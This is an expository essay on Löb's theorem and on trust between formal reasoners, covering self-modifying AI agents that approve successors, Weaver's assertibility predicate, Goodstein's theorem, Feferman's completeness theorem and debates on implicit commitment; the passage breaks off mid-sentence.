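A proof that the Goldbach conjecture is provable would require her to trust PA a little more than a direct proof would. Suppose her credence that PA is both consistent and right in its existential claims is 0.998. A direct PA proof of the conjecture would justify a credence of at least 0.999, but a PA proof that the conjecture is provable would guarantee only 0.998. This difference matters only if she treats trust in PA's consistency separately from trust in its existential claims. If she looked for a solution to an equation because PA proved that one exists, she would already be trusting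 PA's existential claims.

She can make these judgments because she can use premises that PA does not prove. A machine that acts only on what it has proved in PA cannot use them. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

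## Why can a formal reasoner not simply trust reasoning like its own?

A machine that acts only on what it has proved in PA would save much work if it could prove the soundness scheme □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every sentence φ. It could then use another PA reasoner's theorems without seeing the proofs. Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if PA proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then PA also proves φ.

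Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H for which it proves H ↔ □H, so that H amounts to the claim that H is provable. The answer was unclear because H could be true and provable or false and unprovable without any obvious conflict. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that H is provable, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains. PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

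If PA already proves φ, it trivially proves □φ → φ, because any "if" statement with a provable conclusion is provable. Löb's theorem shows that PA proves □φ → φ only in this case. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If PA could prove the seemingly obvious statement "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If PA is sound, it cannot refute the statement either, because a refutation would mean that the hypothesis is both provable and false.

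### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma supplies. For any formula F(x) about a number x, the lemma gives a sentence K for which PA proves that K is equivalent to F(code of K), where the code of K is a number. To build K, take the function d that turns the code of any formula θ(x) into the code of the sentence we get by replacing x with θ's own code. This function is computable, so it can be defined in PA. Let β(x) be the formula F(d(x)), and let K be β(code of β), which is F(d(code of β)). Since d(code of β) is the code of K, K is equivalent to F(code of K).

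The proof also uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays formulated them in 1939, and Löb later simplified them.

- D1: If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- D2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because PA can check any particular proof. D2 holds because we can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A and add B as the final line. D3 is D1 proved inside PA, and the full proof takes about a dozen pages. D3 also follows from the theorem about existential claims that gave the short proof of □S.

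Löb's argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true", which PA cannot define for its own sentences, with "provable".

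Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K equivalent to "if K is provable, then φ". PA can then prove every line of the following table.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K ↔ (□K → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | K → (□K → φ) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(K → (□K → φ)) | Line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □K → □(□K → φ) | Line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □K → (□□K → □φ) | Line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □K → □□K | D3 |
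| 7 | □K → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 9 | □K → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | K | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □K | Line 10 and D1 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for any φ, so PA can prove that if K is provable, then so is φ. The proof needs the assumption in line 8 to get from there to φ itself.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is the contradiction ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove ⊥. Switching from PA to ZFC doesn't help, because the diagonal lemma and the three conditions also hold for ZFC.

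### Reasoners with beliefs about their own beliefs

The logician Raymond Smullyan presented these ideas in *Forever Undecided* through puzzles set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A visitor to the island is a "reasoner of type 1" if he believes every tautology and believes Y whenever he believes both X and "if X, then Y".

Suppose a native tells the visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." If the visitor came to believe that the native is a knight, and was aware of believing it, he would conclude that the native had said something false and was a knave, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. A consistent visitor therefore never believes that the native is a knight, which means the native told the truth. Suppose the visitor is also "stable", meaning that he believes a claim whenever he believes that he believes it. Then he cannot believe that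 the native is a knave either, because he would have to believe that he will believe the native is a knight, and by stability he would then believe the native is a knight. *Forever Undecided* applies the same reasoning to formal systems and obtains a version of Gödel's first theorem.

To illustrate Löb's theorem, suppose the native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the moon is made of cheese." The native is a knight exactly when this statement is true, which is line 1 of the proof with "believe" in place of "provable". Suppose also that the visitor's beliefs satisfy D1, D2 and D3, and that he thinks, "If I ever believe that the moon is made of cheese, then it is." By the remaining lines of the proof, he will come to believe that the moon is made of cheese. The visitor can avoid this by having no opinion on whether his belief about the moon would be correct.

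The same derivation causes trouble for standard theories of knowledge. Many models in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic called S5, in which "if the agent knows φ, then φ" is an axiom for every φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that S5 becomes inconsistent once its language contains self-referring sentences like K. The axiom itself is uncontroversial, but the trouble arises because S5 also lets the agent use it in its own reasoning. KD45, a common logic of belief, has only the weaker axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, but this is enough to make it inconsistent too. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

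### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to machines that can build other machines or rewrite themselves. They considered an agent that takes an action, such as building a successor, only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result as a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one achieves the goal.

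Suppose that the agent and its successor both use PA, and the goal is to do nothing unsafe. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance, because it is building the successor to find actions that it has not thought of. It can prove that the successor will take an action b only if PA proves that b is safe. To approve the successor, it also needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for the actions that PA already proves safe. The agent has no difficulty with a proof that the successor writes out and hands over, since it can check each line. The obstacle is to trusting proofs that it has not seen. What it lacks is what markovial and Bagiński, in *Tiling Agents*, call trust, a formal proof that whatever conclusions later agents reach will be true.

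An agent with stronger axioms can approve a successor with weaker ones. Let PA₁ be PA with the soundness scheme for PA added, let PA₂ be PA₁ with the soundness scheme for PA₁ added, and so on. An agent that uses PA₃ can approve a successor that uses PA₂, which can approve one that uses PA₁, which can approve one that uses PA. Each successor may be much faster than its predecessor, but it cannot prove some truths that its predecessor could. Successors can become weaker than PA, because a system can sometimes prove that a part of itself is consistent, but each would have to rely on a smaller part than the one before. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes, for example, that ZFC proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms.

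A reasoner is reflectively consistent if it would keep its way of reasoning after examining it, even when free to change it. *Seeking Collaborators* treats the question of when agents have this property as a problem about which of their features survive their own modifications. The agent that uses PA is not reflectively consistent. It finds no fault with PA, but it cannot approve an exact copy of itself, or even its own continued operation tomorrow if it must justify that like any other action.

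A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes a simpler test. The agent would only have to show that its successor acts on proofs in the same system and passes that restriction on to any agent it builds. An exact copy would pass, but so would an agent that uses an unsound system and copies itself faithfully. The comment also points out that the restriction would prevent the agents from ever improving their logic.

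*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues against acting only on proofs. An agent that proves things about the world has to start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable, so its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good reason not to require proof before every action. The objection is weaker for claims of pure arithmetic, which do not depend on such assumptions, though a faulty memory can still spoil a proof. Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether, a point that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong.

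### Limits on proof length

A real reasoner can find only proofs up to a certain length, so it may not need the full soundness scheme. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a PA proof of at most k symbols". For any particular φ and k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ. If φ has a proof that short, then φ is a theorem, so PA also proves the implication. Otherwise, PA can refute □ₖφ by checking every string of up to k symbols, which also proves the implication. But this proof may be as long as the search the reasoner hoped to avoid. A single proof covering every k would be more useful.

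Critch showed that such a proof has the same cost as before. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose PA proves that for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then for some number m, PA proves that p(k) is true for every k greater than m. If p(k) is the same sentence φ for every k, this is Löb's theorem, since every proof falls under some limit. The new result also covers claims that change with k.

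The argument follows the table above but keeps track of proof lengths. For example, Critch replaces D2 with the fact that if A → B has a proof of at most a symbols and A has a proof of at most b symbols, then B has a proof of at most a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant. We can also write k in very few symbols by using binary. If f(k) is large enough to cover these small additions, the length limit never blocks the argument.

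Critch's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each is a copy of FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, both copies cooperate. We might expect both to defect, because each proof seems to require that the other program's cooperation be proved first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

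Both copies cooperate if the limit k is large enough. Let p(k) be the claim that they cooperate. If p(k) has a short enough proof, both searches find it and both programs cooperate, so PA can prove "if p(k) has a short enough proof, then p(k)" for every k from the programs' code. The bounded theorem then gives p(k) for every large enough k. The proof fits within the limit because it uses a self-referring sentence, which takes only a few lines, instead of an endless series of proofs about proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) translated the theory of such programs into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Some of their results depend on an open question about proof lengths, and for these the computer has checked only that the result follows from a particular answer.

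FairBot's code makes the "if" statement true, because the program cooperates whenever it finds a proof. Nothing similar connects the Riemann hypothesis to a search for its proof. Suppose PA had a single proof, covering every limit, that the hypothesis is true if it can be proved within that limit. Then PA would also prove the hypothesis.

### Weaver's four paradoxes

Weaver considers a machine that uses PA and may act only once it has proved some sentence A. He describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which it seems the machine should be allowed to act but this rule prevents it.

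| Paradox | What the machine has proved | What it must prove to act |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | □A, from an assistant's report | A |
| Reflective trust | □A, by its own argument | A |
| Reflectively coherent trust | For every n, □A(n) | For every n, A(n) |
| Disjunctive trust | A or □A | A |

In naturalistic trust, the machine has built an assistant that searches for proofs in PA. It knows exactly how the assistant works, so when the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can conclude □A. But it cannot conclude A without fetching the proof and checking every line. In reflective trust, the machine proves □A without help, but the proof of A may be too long to write out, as in Parikh's example.

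Reflectively coherent trust concerns general claims. The machine may be able to prove each of the claims A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on but not that they all hold, much as Q proves 0 + x = x for each number but not in general. If the machine has also proved that each claim is provable, it would be natural to conclude that A(n) is true for every n.

Weaver proves that no consistent formal system that includes PA can always conclude that a statement is true for every n after proving that it is provable for every n. Let A(n) mean "n is not the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1". PA can prove that A(n) is provable for every n. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n is the code of such a proof, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If PA could conclude from this provability that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

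In the case of disjunctive trust, the machine has proved "A or □A". It may act if A is true, and if A is provable in a sound system, then A is true, so it may act in either case. But it may be unable to prove either A or □A separately. For example, let A be the statement that PA is consistent. Either PA is consistent, or it proves everything, including its own consistency, so PA proves "A or □A". If PA is sound, it proves neither A nor □A.

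### Accepting proofs of proofs

A simple remedy is to change the machine's instructions so that whenever a proof of A would permit it to act, so would a proof of □A, or of □□A, and so on.

This resolves the paradoxes of naturalistic and reflective trust. Suppose the assistant reports a proof of A, and the machine has proved that if A is true, opening a valve is safe. By D1, the machine can prove □(A → the valve is safe to open). Since it also has □A, it can use D2 to derive □(the valve is safe to open). Under the new instructions, the machine may then open the valve.

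If PA is sound, the new instructions save time but, like Parikh's rule, add no theorems. The remedy therefore fails for the other two paradoxes, in which A may have no proof in PA at all. PA cannot in general derive □(for every n, A(n)) from "for every n, □A(n)", nor can it in general derive A with any number of boxes in front from "A or □A".

Weaver considers two other changes and rejects both. The first lets the machine delete the word "provable" from a theorem and act on what remains. This fails because PA proves that if its consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable, and deleting "provable" leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1". The second gives the machine a new predicate for truth. A truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it leads to the liar paradox, and one that applies only to sentences of PA does not cover proofs that use the new predicate.

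Letting every reasoner accept whatever a reasoner with the same standards has proved would be simpler than counting boxes, but it could lead them to accept false statements. Suppose that in a world with no beginning, a mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor has proved it, and she has carefully confirmed that he works to her standards. His proof is that his own advisor proved it, and so on back forever. Everyone in the chain has followed the rule, but nobody has ever derived the theorem from the axioms, so the same chain could support 0 = 1.

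The rule isn't safe for a formal system, even though real chains of mathematicians have a first member. Suppose we add to PA the axiom scheme "whatever this system proves, including with the help of this scheme, is true". The new system then proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in the new system. By Löb's theorem, it proves every φ.

Counting boxes prevents the endless chain. Suppose a reasoner who has a proof of A reports A with the number 0, and anyone who relies on a report numbered n must report A with the number n + 1. If someone reports A with the number 12, we can follow the chain back through at most 12 people to someone who has a proof. The chain must end because a whole number cannot keep decreasing forever. In the series from PA₃ down to PA, the decreasing strength of the axioms also prevents an endless chain, but with numbered reports everyone can keep using PA.

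The drawback is that the machine needs to know the number. If it learns from a report only that A has some number, it can prove that A with some number of boxes in front is true, but it cannot tell how many boxes, so it is not permitted to act. It would therefore ignore another machine that followed the same rules but left the numbers out of its reports.

*Tiling Agents with Transfinite Parametric Polymorphism* describes agents whose goal includes the counter. Such an agent aims only to keep the world safe for at least κ steps, where κ is a number it never learns. It can always approve a successor of the same kind, but it accepts that its successors might be inconsistent after κ steps, because its goal covers nothing beyond that point.

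### Assertible sentences

Weaver's own solution is to give the machine a new predicate, "assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in some particular formal system. The axioms for the predicate include the following:

- "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are, and similarly for "or".
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when each A(n) is.
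- If "if A, then B" is assertible and A is assertible, so is B.
- If A, then A is assertible. Weaver calls this capture.

Weaver leaves out the reverse of capture, "if A is assertible, then A", which he calls release. Accepting release would mean affirming every justification at once, including those that rely on release itself, much as in the chain of advisors.

Release would also produce a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L is true, then by capture it is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. Suppose we also had release. If L were assertible, it would be true, but we have shown that it is false. So L is not assertible. But L is equivalent to that statement, so L is also true. Without release, the argument shows only that L is false, which is not a contradiction. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for sentences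 about assertibility, because that law would make a contradiction assertible.

The full system consists of PA, the axioms for "assertible", and one more axiom, which makes all the others assertible. This system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, because each axiom is assertible and each step of a proof preserves assertibility. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. As before, it can show that "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" is provable for every n. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and so is the general claim that no n is the code of such a proof.

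This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system proves "if A is provable, then A is assertible" but has no general way to get from "A is assertible" to A.

A machine that may act once it has proved that A is assertible can handle all four of Weaver's situations. A is assertible if an assistant that uses the full system proves A, or if the machine itself proves □A. If the machine proves that A(n) is provable for every n, then each A(n) is assertible, and so is the general claim. If it proves "A or □A", then A is assertible either way, by capture if A holds and because it is provable if □A holds.

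To let the machine act on such sentences, its designers need some assurance that assertible sentences are true. Weaver proves that if PA is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that its assertibility is itself assertible, and so on. Designers who trust PA can therefore rely on the machine's conclusions about arithmetic. But their assurance comes from their own belief that PA is sound, which the machine has not proved.

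### Belief from outside the system

If the designers may rely on a belief they have not proved, perhaps the machine may too. No formal system can guarantee that its symbols describe the world correctly. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason perfectly from the rules it has and still misjudge a position. On this view, anyone who uses PA to draw conclusions about numbers already believes, on grounds outside PA, that its theorems are true, and this belief applies equally to theorems that someone else has proved. A machine that acts on its own PA proofs therefore has as much reason to act on its assistant's, and the obstacle appears only if we require it to prove PA sound first.

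If believing that PA is sound has no effect on what the machine does, the machine still cannot act when it learns □A. If the belief does have an effect, the machine is in practice using PA₁, which is PA with its soundness added, even if its designers store the belief separately from the axioms. It can then trust an assistant that uses only PA. But a successor built the same way would also use PA₁, and believing that PA is sound is not the same as believing that PA₁ is. The machine could adopt the belief that PA together with this very belief is sound, but adding that belief as an axiom would make its system inconsistent.

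A defender of the outside belief can answer that every machine in the series should hold it but accept only proofs in PA. Each machine could then use every other machine's theorems without needing weaker axioms than its predecessor, much like the instruction to accept □A in place of A. But this does not work for the decision to build a successor, because the machine's reason for thinking that the successor will act safely includes the belief that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove. A successor that may decide only on the basis of PA proofs could not make the same decision about its own successor.

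Löb's theorem is therefore not an obstacle for a person who uses PA as a tool. She never acted only on what PA proves, and she can accept a colleague's theorem for the same reason that she accepts her own. The theorem becomes an obstacle if she tries to put all her reasons, including her reason for trusting the system, into a single formal system. She can add the soundness of PA to her axioms, but she is then reasoning in PA₁, which proves sentences that have no PA proof of any length.

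## What if the more capable reasoner relies on stronger axioms?

A person who accepts PA may hear of a theorem about whole numbers that has a proof in set theory but none in PA. The best-known example is a theorem about sequences that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. The sequences can start from any whole number. To start from 4, we write 4 in powers of 2, as 2². We then replace every 2 with a 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. Next we write 26 in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again. The base rises by 1 at each step, and we treat numbers inside exponents the same way.

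The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts from 4 grows for a very long time and takes more than 10 to the power of 121,000,000 steps to reach 0. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
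| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The proof uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes directly after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ω + 1 comes after ω. The last column of the table shows the ordinals we get by replacing the base with ω. Raising the base therefore doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 always makes it smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the sequence of numbers must end, and it can only end at 0.

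Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this theorem if PA is consistent. PA does prove, for each particular starting number, that the sequence reaches 0. It also proves that for every n, there is a PA proof that the sequence from n reaches 0. But it cannot conclude from this that every sequence reaches 0, which is the difficulty Weaver described as reflectively coherent trust.

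A reasoner limited to PA could accept the theorem because set theory proves it. She would then be trusting axioms about infinite sets, at least when they lead to claims of this form. But she could accept the theorem while trusting much less. "The sequence from n reaches 0" is an existential claim, since it means that some step of the sequence is 0. If PA's existential theorems are all true, Goodstein's theorem follows. The converse also holds, so accepting the theorem commits her to exactly this much trust in PA.

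She needs a premise slightly more general than the soundness scheme. For a formula A(x), it is the single sentence "for every n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n)". The uniform soundness scheme consists of all sentences of this form.

### Adding soundness again and again

In 1939, Alan Turing studied series like PA, PA₁, PA₂, …, in which each system adds the assumption that the one before it is sound. He called them "ordinal logics". He continued them past the finite steps by combining all the systems so far into one, PA_ω, and then adding the assumption that PA_ω is sound to get PA_ω₊₁.

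To add the soundness of PA_ω, we need a computer program that lists its axioms, and the result depends on which program we choose. Turing showed that for every true claim of the form "every number passes a finite check", some choice of program leads to a proof by step ω + 1 (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*).

The Goldbach conjecture shows how this works. Suppose a program lists the axioms of a system S. It tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and after each number that satisfies the conjecture, it adds the axioms of the next system in the series PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on. If it ever finds a counterexample, it adds the soundness scheme for S itself. (A program can refer to its own output by a method like the diagonal lemma.)

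Now we add the soundness of S, as the next step in the series. In the new system, we can argue as follows:

1. Suppose the Goldbach conjecture has a counterexample. Then S contains its own soundness scheme.
2. By Löb's theorem, S then proves a contradiction.
3. But S is sound, so it proves no contradiction. The conjecture therefore has no counterexample.

If the conjecture is true, S is PA_ω, and this is a correct proof in a sound system. If the conjecture is false, the same proof still exists, but S is inconsistent. The same method would "prove" that every number is less than 1,000. Someone who has the proof therefore learns nothing from it until she knows whether S is PA_ω, which requires knowing whether the conjecture is true.

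### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that a series of this kind could reach every true arithmetical sentence. In 1962, Solomon Feferman refuted this for the ordinary soundness scheme but proved it for the uniform one. For every true arithmetical sentence φ, there is a path through the ordinals along which repeatedly adding uniform soundness eventually yields a proof of φ.

Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult, and Pakhomov and colleagues give shorter ones. One of them uses a method that Kurt Schütte published in 1956, which searches systematically for a way to make φ false. If φ is true, every line of the search comes to a dead end, and if φ is false, some line continues forever. A program can arrange all the stages of the search in an ordering L so that φ is true exactly when L is well-ordered, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. If we add uniform soundness at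 every position in L, and once more at the end, the resulting system proves φ.

This gives no method for finding out whether φ is true. We can write down L for any sentence, true or false, but we should trust the systems along L only if L is well-ordered, which is equivalent to φ.

Pakhomov and colleagues prove bounds that show how little the length of the path matters. They classify sentences by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a finite check. The Goldbach conjecture has a single "for every". The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 has a "for every" followed by a "there is". For a true sentence that starts with "for every" and has at most 2n + 1 of these alternating quantifiers, a path of length ω^n + 1 is enough. So if the Goldbach conjecture is true, two steps are enough, because n is 0 and ω⁰ is 1. If the claim about pairs of primes is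 true, n is 1 and ω + 1 steps are enough.

These lengths are the best possible in general, since some true sentences with 2n quantifiers have no proof along any path of length ω^n or less. Feferman's construction needed paths of length up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). The new bounds allow any ordering that a program can compute and PA can prove is linear. With the more restricted notation Turing and Feferman used, the corresponding upper bound is ω^(n+1) + 1.

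Some single paths even lead to every arithmetical truth, though no program can follow one. If a program could, it would list the axioms of a consistent system that proves every arithmetical truth, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports the stronger result that no such path has a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that...", followed by a condition that is only about numbers. Feferman emphasized that his theorem has limited significance for what we can know.

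In the early steps, by contrast, someone who trusts PA and uses the obvious program to list the axioms of PA₁, PA₂ and PA_ω can see that she is adding only the soundness of systems she already trusts. This doesn't settle whether she must add it.

### Does accepting a system commit us to its soundness?

According to the implicit commitment thesis, accepting a mathematical system commits a person to its consistency, and perhaps also to its soundness. If the thesis holds for uniform soundness, a person who accepts PA is already committed to Goodstein's theorem and doesn't need to trust set theory to accept it.

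In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel argued that someone who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct must perceive with the same certainty that they are consistent. Brauer (2022) also argues from mathematical certainty in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform soundness from two principles that look weaker:

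- If a fast procedure turns every proof in one system into a proof of the same sentence in another, then accepting the second system brings all the commitments of the first.
- If a very weak theory can show that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting the system brings a commitment to "for every n, A(n)".

PA proves every sentence of the form "if p is a PA proof of A(n), then A(n)", where p and n are particular numbers, for the same reason that it proves □ₖφ → φ for any particular limit k on proof length. We can therefore add all these sentences as axioms without adding any theorems, and by the first principle, this adds no commitments either. But once they are axioms, the second principle commits us to uniform soundness for A, the general claim that for every p and n, if p is a PA proof of A(n), then A(n).

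Either principle alone is harmless. The first holds even if a person's commitments are just the theorems of her system, and the second yields no new theorems of arithmetic when applied only to PA's usual axioms. A critic can object that the two don't fit together, because the second depends on which sentences we list as axioms, while the first implies that the list makes no difference. A person who accepts PA because its usual axioms seem evident may not find it equally evident that infinitely many long theorems, relabeled as axioms, are all true. But if she doesn't accept that they are all true, she is in the awkward position of accepting the sentence for every p and n and knowing that she does.

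The thesis can also commit people to more than they expect. The system U, which is PA with □⊥ added, is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency. Under the thesis, anyone who accepted U would be committed to its soundness, and so to a contradiction. If the thesis is right, then, consistency is not enough to make a system safe to accept.

### Positions that stop at a system

The philosopher Walter Dean objected that some views in the foundations of mathematics justify a particular system and nothing stronger. He called such a system epistemically stable. If a person can reasonably accept a system on grounds that don't extend to its soundness, accepting it doesn't commit her to its soundness.

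Nicolai and Piazza discuss three such positions in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*. William Tait identified the strictly finite part of mathematics with primitive recursive arithmetic, which is weaker than PA. Daniel Isaacson held that PA contains exactly the truths we can recognize from our understanding of numbers alone, and that proving Goodstein's theorem therefore requires ideas from outside arithmetic. Edward Nelson accepted only systems too weak to prove that exponentiation always produces a number.

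Isaacson's position does not seem to count against believing that PA is sound. Someone who holds it can believe Goodstein's theorem and deny that it belongs to arithmetic proper. Tait's position is a better example for Dean. Tait's finitist accepts each primitive recursive function as he constructs it, but he has no general concept of such a function. A claim about all the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic therefore does not just restate what he already accepts. He also cannot describe where his reasoning stops, although an outsider can see it.

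Nicolai and Piazza argue that all three positions are compatible with the thesis. In their view, accepting a system always brings certain fixed commitments, but whether it also brings a commitment to its soundness may depend on why a person accepts it.

Martin Fischer, Leon Horsten and Carlo Nicolai replied by appealing to entitlement, a notion they took from the philosopher Crispin Wright. An entitlement is a warrant to rely on something without evidence for it, as long as one has no reason to doubt it and one's project depends on it. In *On Reflection* (2021), Horsten likewise argues that a person who reflects on a system she accepts can reach a warranted belief in new principles without having justified them. Dean's finitist might then be entitled to believe that his system is consistent without having a justification for that belief.

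This explains how a person could be right to move from PA to its soundness even though no proof in PA could support the move. But an entitlement only permits the move. It doesn't show that the finitist would be mistaken to decline it, so it supports a weaker claim than the implicit commitment thesis. It also depends on the person's existing trust. A skeptic about ZFC isn't entitled to believe that ZFC is consistent just because set theorists believe it is.

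*Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Heck 2025) examines a sample of arguments for the thesis and finds them all inadequate. If the thesis were true, a consistency proof could never give anyone a reason to believe that a system is consistent, since anyone who accepted the premises would already be committed to the conclusion. Heck suggests that a soundness proof should instead explain why the system's theorems are true. On that view, a stronger reasoner's proof that PA is sound could be valuable to someone who already trusts PA, even if it didn't make her more confident.

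### Can PA vouch for itself after all?

The logician Sergei Artemov argues in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that PA can establish its own consistency without stronger axioms. Gödel's second theorem is about a single sentence, "for every x, x is not the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1". Artemov points out that PA cannot rule out infinite "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, so in PA the sentence covers "codes" that do not belong to any real proof. He instead takes consistency to be a list of separate claims, one for each ordinary number n, that n is not the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1.

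Artemov proves the list with what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program that produces a PA proof of the nth claim for any n, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. Given the code of a PA proof d, the program computes how complex the formulas in d are. Then, as in Pudlak's theorem about proofs of limited length, it uses a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity to show that every line of d is true, and therefore that 0 = 1 is not a line of d.

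Artemov notes that mathematicians use proofs of this kind all the time. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a method for calculating the product's coefficients and proving them correct. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so they don't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

In 2019, Heck objected on a mailing list for logicians that provability of each separate claim is too weak to count as consistency. Even a weak part of PA proves that each such claim is provable for PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. The argument is the one Weaver used for PA, and it relies on the fact that an inconsistent system proves everything. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Heck had misunderstood the proposal, which Artemov's own paper had contrasted with this weaker notion.

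The program in a selector proof can use the same trick, however. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes one that checks whether n is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If it is, the program uses the contradiction to derive that it isn't. PA proves that this program always succeeds, but the program gives no reason to think that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes such programs by requiring the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. He argues that the usual approach also depends on an informal judgment, because logicians have to decide which formula expresses consistency. That is fair, but it means that the formal PA proof cannot by itself justify trust in PA. The justification has to come from the argument about truth, which will convince only someone who already accepts PA's axioms.

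Freund (2019) raised a different problem in *Provability of Consistency*. Ordinary consistency guarantees that a claim like the Goldbach conjecture is true if PA proves it, but PA cannot derive this guarantee from Artemov's list. Artemov called Freund's points "mathematically correct, but not quite relevant", because he aimed to prove consistency as David Hilbert had defined it. But for someone deciding whether to believe a theorem whose proof she hasn't seen, this guarantee is the main reason to care about consistency. If she has the proof, she can check without a selector that its last line is not 0 = 1.

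The method also does not extend to much stronger reasoners. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) relates a selector proof in PA of a theory's consistency to a proof that the theory is consistent if PA is. PA can give selector proofs of consistency for some slightly stronger systems. But Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed in 2019 that it cannot do so for any system, such as ZFC, that includes PA and the ordinary statement of PA's consistency. Grobner shows that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, can give a selector proof of its own consistency by collecting the finitely many axioms used in each proof. That doesn't help a reasoner who has only PA decide whether to trust set theory.

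### Believing that a system never errs

Trust in another reasoner can itself act as a new axiom. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result about AI systems that answer questions or abstain. They use three strict definitions:

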